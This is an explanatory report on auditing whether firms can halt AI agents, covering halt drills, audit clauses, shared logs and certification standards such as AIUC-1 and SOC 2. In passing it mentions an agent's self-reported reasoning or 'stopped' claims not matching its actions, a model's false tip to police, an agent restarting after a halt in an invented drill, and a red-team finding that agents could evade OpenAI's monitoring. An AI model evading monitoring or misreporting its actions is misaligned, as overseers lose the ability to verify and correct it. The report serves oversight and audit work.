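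Firms rarely publish their internal risk registers, so outsiders can't count how many include a tested time for halting an agent or a monetary figure for residual loss. The available evidence comes from surveys, anonymous case studies and companies' statements to investors.

For a report published in January 2026, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents, while 74% expected it to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. According to Deloitte, the others lack safeguards such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make without approval, monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and a full record of the agent's actions.

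Without these, a firm would struggle to complete an entry like the wholesaler's. If it had no monitoring, for example, it couldn't name a trigger for stopping the agent. However, the survey doesn't show how many firms lack each item. "Mature" is also the respondents' own judgement, so a firm with one well-controlled agent might answer "no", while one with a long policy and no tests might answer "yes". Deloitte also sells advice on governance.

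ISACA's poll gives some support to the more pessimistic reading. Only 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, and 20% didn't know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation. 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. The questions covered AI in general, not just agents.

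The Financial Stability Board's case studies show that detailed inventories are possible, but provide little evidence of how common they are. As AIUC notes, the main operational cases in the draft lean towards large or internationally active banks. Such banks have risk departments and supervisors that a wholesaler or a chain of dental clinics doesn't.

Listed companies in the US have to describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. In its 2024 report, for example, Microsoft warned that poor practices in developing or deploying AI, whether its own or others', could harm individuals, customers or society. Such statements help protect a company from claims that it misled investors, so its lawyers have reason to word them broadly. They seldom give investors the details that matter in a risk register, such as who owns the risk, how fast the company can stop an agent and how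 much of the loss it would bear.

US rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose which management positions or committees are responsible for cybersecurity risk. The rules define a cybersecurity threat as a potential unauthorised occurrence on the company's systems. A company could therefore argue, as an insurer might, that a mistake by an AI agent with a valid credential falls outside the definition.

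## How audits check containment claims

The wholesaler's risk register records a halt test that took seven minutes, but a manager can type in a date and a number without running a test. An audit checks such a claim against evidence, and the auditor should be someone other than the person who made the claim. How much the audit proves depends on the evidence the auditor examined.

### Four grades of evidence

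Suppose the IT provider that installs updates for forty clients tells the dental clinics, "We can stop this agent in five minutes." An auditor could look at four grades of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Who may order a stop, who carries it out, and how fast they should be | That anyone has built the means to do it |
| A control that exists | That the stop button ended the agent's program at least once | That it works at 3 a.m., with a full queue or after the next update |
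| A record over time | How long each recorded stop took | Stops that nobody recorded, and faults that have not yet happened |
| Live test by an outsider | How long a stop takes when the provider doesn't choose the moment | How long it will take once the model, tools or workload change |

A policy is weak evidence that an agent can be stopped, but an auditor can sometimes find good evidence in it that the stop will fail. For example, without testing the agent, the auditor might notice that the policy names an engineer who left in March.

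An auditor can check that the control exists by inspecting the settings or watching an engineer press the button. Engineers who know the auditor is coming will have the right person at the desk and probably a quiet system, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the night shift could do the same.

A record over time supports a finding of operating effectiveness, which means that the control worked during that time. Stops are rare, though, so the record may be short. If the drills are independent, four successful quarterly drills rule out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Twelve successful monthly drills would lower that figure to about 22%. The calculation is too pessimistic about faults such as a wrong phone number, which a single drill would reveal because they would spoil every drill until somebody fixed them.

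The record also has to be complete, since a provider might leave out a stop that took an hour. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) address a similar problem with lists of AI tools by having auditors compare the list with other documents before sampling from it. An auditor could likewise compare the provider's list of stops with the host's record of revoked credentials and the emergency line's call log.

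A live test by an outsider is the strongest and most expensive of the four kinds of evidence. The clinics need it for an agent that can change 300 computers in under an hour, but not for one that only drafts replies to support tickets.

### The right to audit

A client generally can't inspect its vendor's systems unless the contract allows it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* therefore have auditors confirm that a client's procurement policies state what audits the client requires of vendors.

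Bridge and colleagues put audit rights among the security terms of their model agreement, directly after the duty to report incidents. They define a "subprocessor" as any third party the supplier engages that handles the client's data, including cloud hosts and model providers. A client can use this definition to extend its audit rights to those companies.

Their definition of an "AI security incident" is less helpful. Its non-exhaustive list includes attacks such as prompt injection and model theft, as well as leaks of data between customers, but not an agent's own mistakes. If a contract allowed a special audit only after such an incident, the supplier could try to refuse one when its agent had installed a faulty update with a valid credential.

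For the clinics, an audit clause suited to an agent could read:

> (1) The Supplier will keep the Records listed in the Schedule for 13 months, with a copy that neither the Agent nor the staff who run it can alter. (2) The Supplier will give the Client the relevant Records within two working days of any Action outside the Schedule, and of any suspension that fails or takes longer than five minutes. (3) The Client or its auditor may order and time a suspension up to four times a year, at times the Client chooses. (4) The Supplier will obtain matching rights from each Subprocessor or name, before signature, any that refuse.

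Thirteen months covers the year between annual audits, with a month to spare. It is also much longer than the 72 days Anthropic took to discover its model's false tip to the police. The words "at a time the Client chooses" in paragraph 3 make the exercise a test rather than a demonstration.

Paragraph 4 allows for refusals because a large model provider is unlikely to let a small IT firm's clients inspect its systems. The provider may offer a published audit report instead. If the clinics know this before they sign, they can avoid relying on the provider to stop the agent.

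The IT provider could reasonably object to paragraph 3, because it would face 160 drills a year if all forty clients used their right in full. One alternative is a pooled audit, in which a single auditor tests the supplier for all its clients. AIUC notes that the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance already discusses pooled audits for banks. A pooled drill can test what the clients share, such as the emergency line and the program that runs the agent, but each client still has to check that it can revoke its own credential.

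### Records held by several companies

When an agent goes wrong, or an auditor wants to time a stop, no single company usually has the whole record:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The task, and everything the agent read | Service firm | Whether a manager's instruction, hidden text or the model's own error led to the action |
| Model version and requests sent to the model | Model provider, perhaps with a copy at the service firm | Which version ran, and whether requests continued after the stop |
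| Each tool call, its result and the credential used | Service firm | What the agent tried to do |
| Commands accepted and carried out | Host | What changed, and when the last change happened |
| Alarms, approvals and the order to stop | The company whose staff acted | When the five minutes began |

AIUC recommends relying on such execution records rather than the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. It would treat a model's summary of its reasoning as an unverified explanation. An auditor who finds "I have now stopped all activity" in an agent's output should therefore check the host's log.

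Even complete records may give the wrong response time if the companies' clocks disagree. Suppose the service firm's log shows that the agent's last command came four minutes and forty seconds after the clinics' call, just inside the limit. If the firm's clock runs ninety seconds behind the phone system's, the command actually came six minutes and ten seconds after the call. The companies can prevent disputes over timing by synchronising their clocks, or by each sending a test signal at the start of a drill and noting the difference.

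The records also need a common label, such as a task number attached to every request, command and sub-agent, so that an auditor can match the logs. The label matters most for sub-agents, which may use their own credentials.

Some records may be deleted before anyone needs them. If the model provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the clinics discover a fault after 40, only the service firm's copy remains. The firm has an interest in the result, so the clinics are safer if someone else stores that copy.

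Confidentiality is also an obstacle, because the service firm can't hand over a log that mixes the clinics' data with other clients' data. The firm can avoid this problem by keeping the logs separate from the start, since separating them after an incident is slow and makes it hard to show that nothing relevant has disappeared.

### Running a halt drill

A halt drill starts a harmless fault and times how long staff take to respond. It needs a close copy of the real system, with the same agent software, model, permissions, host and kind of queue. For the clinics, 300 virtual computers could stand in for the real ones.

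The auditor plants an update with a wrong version number, and the agent begins installing it at its usual rate of six computers a minute. A sub-agent is already running, and another job is due at midnight. One manager at each company knows about the drill, but the night shift doesn't. An invented but plausible result might look like this:

| Event | Time | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the first wrong update | 22:40:00 | |
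| Alarm sounds | 22:46:00 | |
| Clinics call the emergency line | 22:48:00 | 0 min |
| Service firm ends the agent's program | 22:51:40 | 3 min 40 s |
| Host finishes the last queued installation | 22:57:30 | 9 min 30 s |
| Midnight job starts a new copy of the agent | 00:00:00 | 1 h 12 min |

The IT provider can truthfully report that it kept its promise, because the contract measures the time from the call until the program ends. But installations continued for almost six minutes after the program ended, because the host had already accepted 35 of them. After the last one, 105 computers had the wrong update, including 57 updated after the call, and the agent then started again.

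The auditor should therefore record when the program ended and when the client's systems last changed. The auditor should also wait long enough for scheduled work to come due, because an audit that ended at 23:00 would have missed the restart.

The auditor needs to check four kinds of queued work: installations the host has accepted, tasks waiting in the agent's own software, jobs scheduled for later, and automatic retries of failed jobs. The auditor can plant one numbered task of each kind before the test, then check whether staff found each one and whether it ran. The provider's list of unfinished jobs should contain every planted task that had not run when the agent stopped. If any are missing, the provider can't be sure that it has stopped everything in a real incident.

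The parties should agree before the drill on what counts as failure, because afterwards each of them will have a reason to excuse the result. For this agent, any of the following would be enough:

- a change on a client computer after the time limit, unless the provider had listed it as a queued job for the host to cancel;
- a planted task missing from the list of unfinished jobs;
- a restart of the agent, or a switch to another model, without the client's consent;
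- any use of a credential other than the agent's own;
- a half-updated computer that nobody has undertaken to repair;
- records from different companies that the auditor can't reconcile.

The drill above fails because of the restart, even if the provider listed all 35 installations. The provider would then fix the scheduler and repeat the drill, because the first fault may have hidden another.

A stop can also affect too many clients. If the engineer can protect the clinics only by shutting down the agent for all forty clients, she may hesitate in a real incident. Testing with one client won't reveal this problem, so the test environment should include at least two.

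Even a close copy of the real system leaves out some of what can go wrong, such as an old script that nobody remembered to reproduce. The provider can reduce this gap by briefly stopping the agent in production, during a quiet hour, while it is doing something harmless. The provider should repeat the full drill whenever the agent gets faster or gains new permissions.

### What five standards require

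A client that can't run its own drill may rely on a certificate or an auditor's report. Five standards come up often for AI suppliers, and none of them sets a maximum time for stopping an agent:

| Standard | What the assessment covers | What it requires on human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | How a firm manages AI | The firm works out what oversight its systems need |
| SOC 2 | Controls that a service company describes, mainly for security | Nothing specific to AI agents |
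| HITRUST's AI requirements | The security of an AI application | Operators can evaluate outputs and intervene in actions |
| STAR for AI | Controls for AI security, with or without an outside audit | Processes for human oversight and control |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or group of agents | Users can pause, stop or redirect the agent, but the requirement is optional |

An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a firm has a working process for managing AI. The auditor may look at one agent as an example, but the certificate doesn't show that every agent the firm runs is contained.

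SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The company describes its own controls, so an IT provider could include this one: "We test the agent's halt procedure every quarter, and it takes no more than five minutes." For a Type 2 report, the auditor would then have to examine the records of those tests. If a client's IT provider already pays for a Type 2 report, asking it to add that sentence may be the cheapest way to get halt times audited.

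HITRUST, whose certificates are common in US healthcare, has the most direct requirement on actions. Human operators must be able to intervene when the AI model starts an action, such as sending an email or changing a record. The requirement applies in every assessment that includes security for AI systems. Assessors look for a policy, a procedure, implementation, measurement and a process for dealing with problems. These levels correspond roughly to the first three grades of evidence. The suggested test of implementation is to review the application and confirm that an operator can intervene. It does not include a timed drill.

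Not every company that runs an agent can use the HITRUST certificate. According to the consultancy Tevora's *Building Trust in AI*, the certificate is an add-on to a general HITRUST assessment and was not designed for firms that only use AI internally or build workflows on other companies' models. Tevora reports that HITRUST planned to cover such firms in 2026. Until it does, the IT provider may not qualify.

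STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's programme for AI services, has levels that involve very different amounts of checking. At Level 1, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company fills in a questionnaire about its controls without any third-party audit. It can add a badge by having an automated service validate the answers. Level 2 builds on a certificate for information security (ISO 27001) or AI management (ISO 42001).

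The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that Level 2, when it launched in November 2025, required an ISO 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and an automated score. An accredited outsider had therefore examined the company's management system, but the company itself supplied the specific answers about controls, and the Alliance describes the scoring service as "AI-driven". A client should find out which route and which version its supplier used.

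The Alliance's guidelines for auditors are more detailed. Auditors check that human operators can oversee the system throughout its life and that the company measures how effective and efficient its oversight is. A halt time would be a natural measure, but the guidelines don't include one. For agents, auditors also check whether users can override actions or confirm them step by step "in sensitive domains".

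The strongest wording comes from a less familiar catalogue, the Secure Controls Framework. *Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces its requirement that authorised people be able to "immediately halt or disable AI agent activity". "Immediately" is stricter than anything in the five standards, but an auditor can't test it without a specific time limit.

### AIUC-1 on pausing and stopping

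AIUC designed AIUC-1 for agents. In the release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft, the relevant requirement is C009, "Enable real-time feedback and intervention". It requires companies to implement "real-time user feedback collection, intervention and actioning mechanisms". The control beneath it gives the example of "providing mechanisms for users to pause, stop, or redirect system behavior".

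C009 is optional, so a company can hold the certificate without it. It sets no time limit and does not require anyone to press the button and measure what happens. It also seems to be written for a customer talking to a voice agent rather than for the clinics' night-shift lead, since it refers to "users" and discusses colour contrast and screen readers. Someone who has to cut off a runaway agent needs to reach its credentials, queued jobs and sub-agents.

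An auditor could accept fairly light evidence for a requirement of this kind. *Flag high risk outputs*, from myctrl.tools, lists a document or policy, renewed every 12 months, as typical evidence for the core control of C007, a neighbouring optional requirement on flagging risky outputs for human review. Similar evidence for a pause button would show what the company intended, but a client wants to know much more than that. A buyer should ask whether its supplier selected C009 and what evidence the auditor saw.

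Other parts of AIUC-1 also mention stopping an AI system. Companies must prepare failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations, with a named person responsible. AIUC-1 lists "system freeze capabilities" as an example of a response, but again doesn't specify a time.

AIUC-1 is much stronger on limiting an agent than on stopping it or reversing its actions. Under the standard, companies should restrict an agent to approved tools, check each call before it runs, and cap the rate and value of transactions. Outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls or goes beyond its scope. The requirement on stopping an agent is optional, and there is no requirement on reversing its actions.

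AIUC-1 requires companies to log inputs, processing steps and outputs. It treats two further measures as supplementary: recording the full chain of an agent's work, including that of its sub-agents, and making the logs tamper-evident. An investigator looking into an incident at the clinics would probably need those two measures most.

AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter than its standard. AIUC recommends that staff be able to "pause, constrain, revoke, or transition the system to a safe state", and that someone test whether this works. If AIUC added this recommendation to C009 and made the requirement compulsory, a certificate would be considerably more useful to a client worried about being able to stop an agent. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it could make this change soon.

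### Who tests, who audits and who certifies

Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, describes four stages of certification in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC identifies gaps in the company's controls, helps the company close them and tests the agent against attacks and other failures. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence. BSI, the British standards body, describes having the same role in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, auditing policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

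The companies that have passed advertise how many tests they underwent. ElevenLabs underwent 5,835. UiPath, which sells office automation software, received its certificate in March 2026 after tests covering "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to the announcement quoted in ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*.

These totals are hard to compare, because a "scenario" may contain many tests or just one. They also don't include how many tests the agents failed at first, or whether any test involved stopping an agent in the middle of a task. The clinics would learn more about halt times from one timed drill than from five thousand attempts to make a voice agent say something offensive, because those attempts don't measure how long a halt takes.

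### Scope, payment and insurance

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises three concerns about this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The first two also apply to SOC 2.

The company under audit chooses the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its systems count as agents and which tools and data flows to include. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But a company that wanted a certificate quickly could choose its least risky agent and put the badge on its home page. A client should check that the audit report covers the agent, model version and tools it is buying.

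The audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and one that finds too many faults may lose the client to another that promises a "fast and easy" audit. Professional rules and the auditor's reputation limit this long-standing problem but don't remove it.

The third concern, which Zeltser considers the most important, is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make available. He compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be inflated.

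Other certification schemes separate helping a client from auditing it. ISO (2025) covers impartiality and conflicts of interest in ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. TÜV Rheinland promises in its *General Conditions and Procedural Guidelines for TRNA Audits* that an auditor has not helped the client set up its management system in the previous two years. AIUC, by contrast, can help a company fix its agent and then test the same agent within weeks. A separate company, Schellman, checks the controls and says it acts only as an assessor. But AIUC still runs the technical tests, which matter most for an agent's behaviour.

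AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent failed. The argument has some force, since a credit rating agency, by contrast with an insurer, didn't have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. But the incentive works only to the extent that AIUC itself bears the loss, only for companies that buy the insurance as well as the certificate, and only for losses the policy covers. If a policy pays only for outsiders' claims, a certified agent could delete its own user's records without costing the insurer anything.

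AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". It also concedes that a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use of the product is properly configured. So even a flawless certificate for the update agent wouldn't show the clinics whether the IT provider had given the agent the right permissions on their computers.

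Certificates also go out of date. If a supplier changes its agent's model, instructions or tools every two weeks, an outsider who tests once a quarter will see about one version in six or seven. AIUC-1 requires the supplier to test and approve important changes itself, but no outsider checks the new version until the next quarterly test. Zeltser advises clients to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

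Recognition by other bodies can make a certificate look better established than it is. IT Brief Australia reports that the Cloud Security Alliance now lets companies display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry. The listing helps a client find certified suppliers, but it isn't a second test of the agent.

### Certificates that proved unreliable

AIUC-1 dates from 2025, so it has little track record. Older certificates in other fields have failed in ways that could recur with agents.

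In September 2013, the US retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, attackers began stealing card details from its tills, eventually taking those of about 40 million cards. Target's security software had raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them in time. The audit may have been correct when it was done. A surprise drill can expose this kind of weakness, where a control exists but the people responsible don't respond to it.

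TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. PIP knew in advance when the auditors would visit, and its staff hid the evidence before they arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud only in 2010. Few suppliers of AI agents are likely to commit fraud on that scale, but any supplier can prepare for an announced visit, for example by putting its best engineer on the night shift.

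### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In late 2026, two model providers gave outsiders much deeper access than an ordinary audit involves. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

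An earlier exercise suggests what such access can uncover. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the exercise began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. An auditor who had read only a monitoring policy would probably have missed both problems.

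These evaluators examine the model providers' own systems, so the clinics can't learn from their reports how fast the IT provider can stop its agent. The clinics could copy the method on a small scale by sending in a tester for a week, with a junior engineer's access and the freedom to report what she finds.

Illinois passed the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers companies that build the most advanced models, not firms that deploy agents on other companies' systems. So if the clinics want an outsider to test the stop, they have to write the right to that test into the contract and settle who pays.
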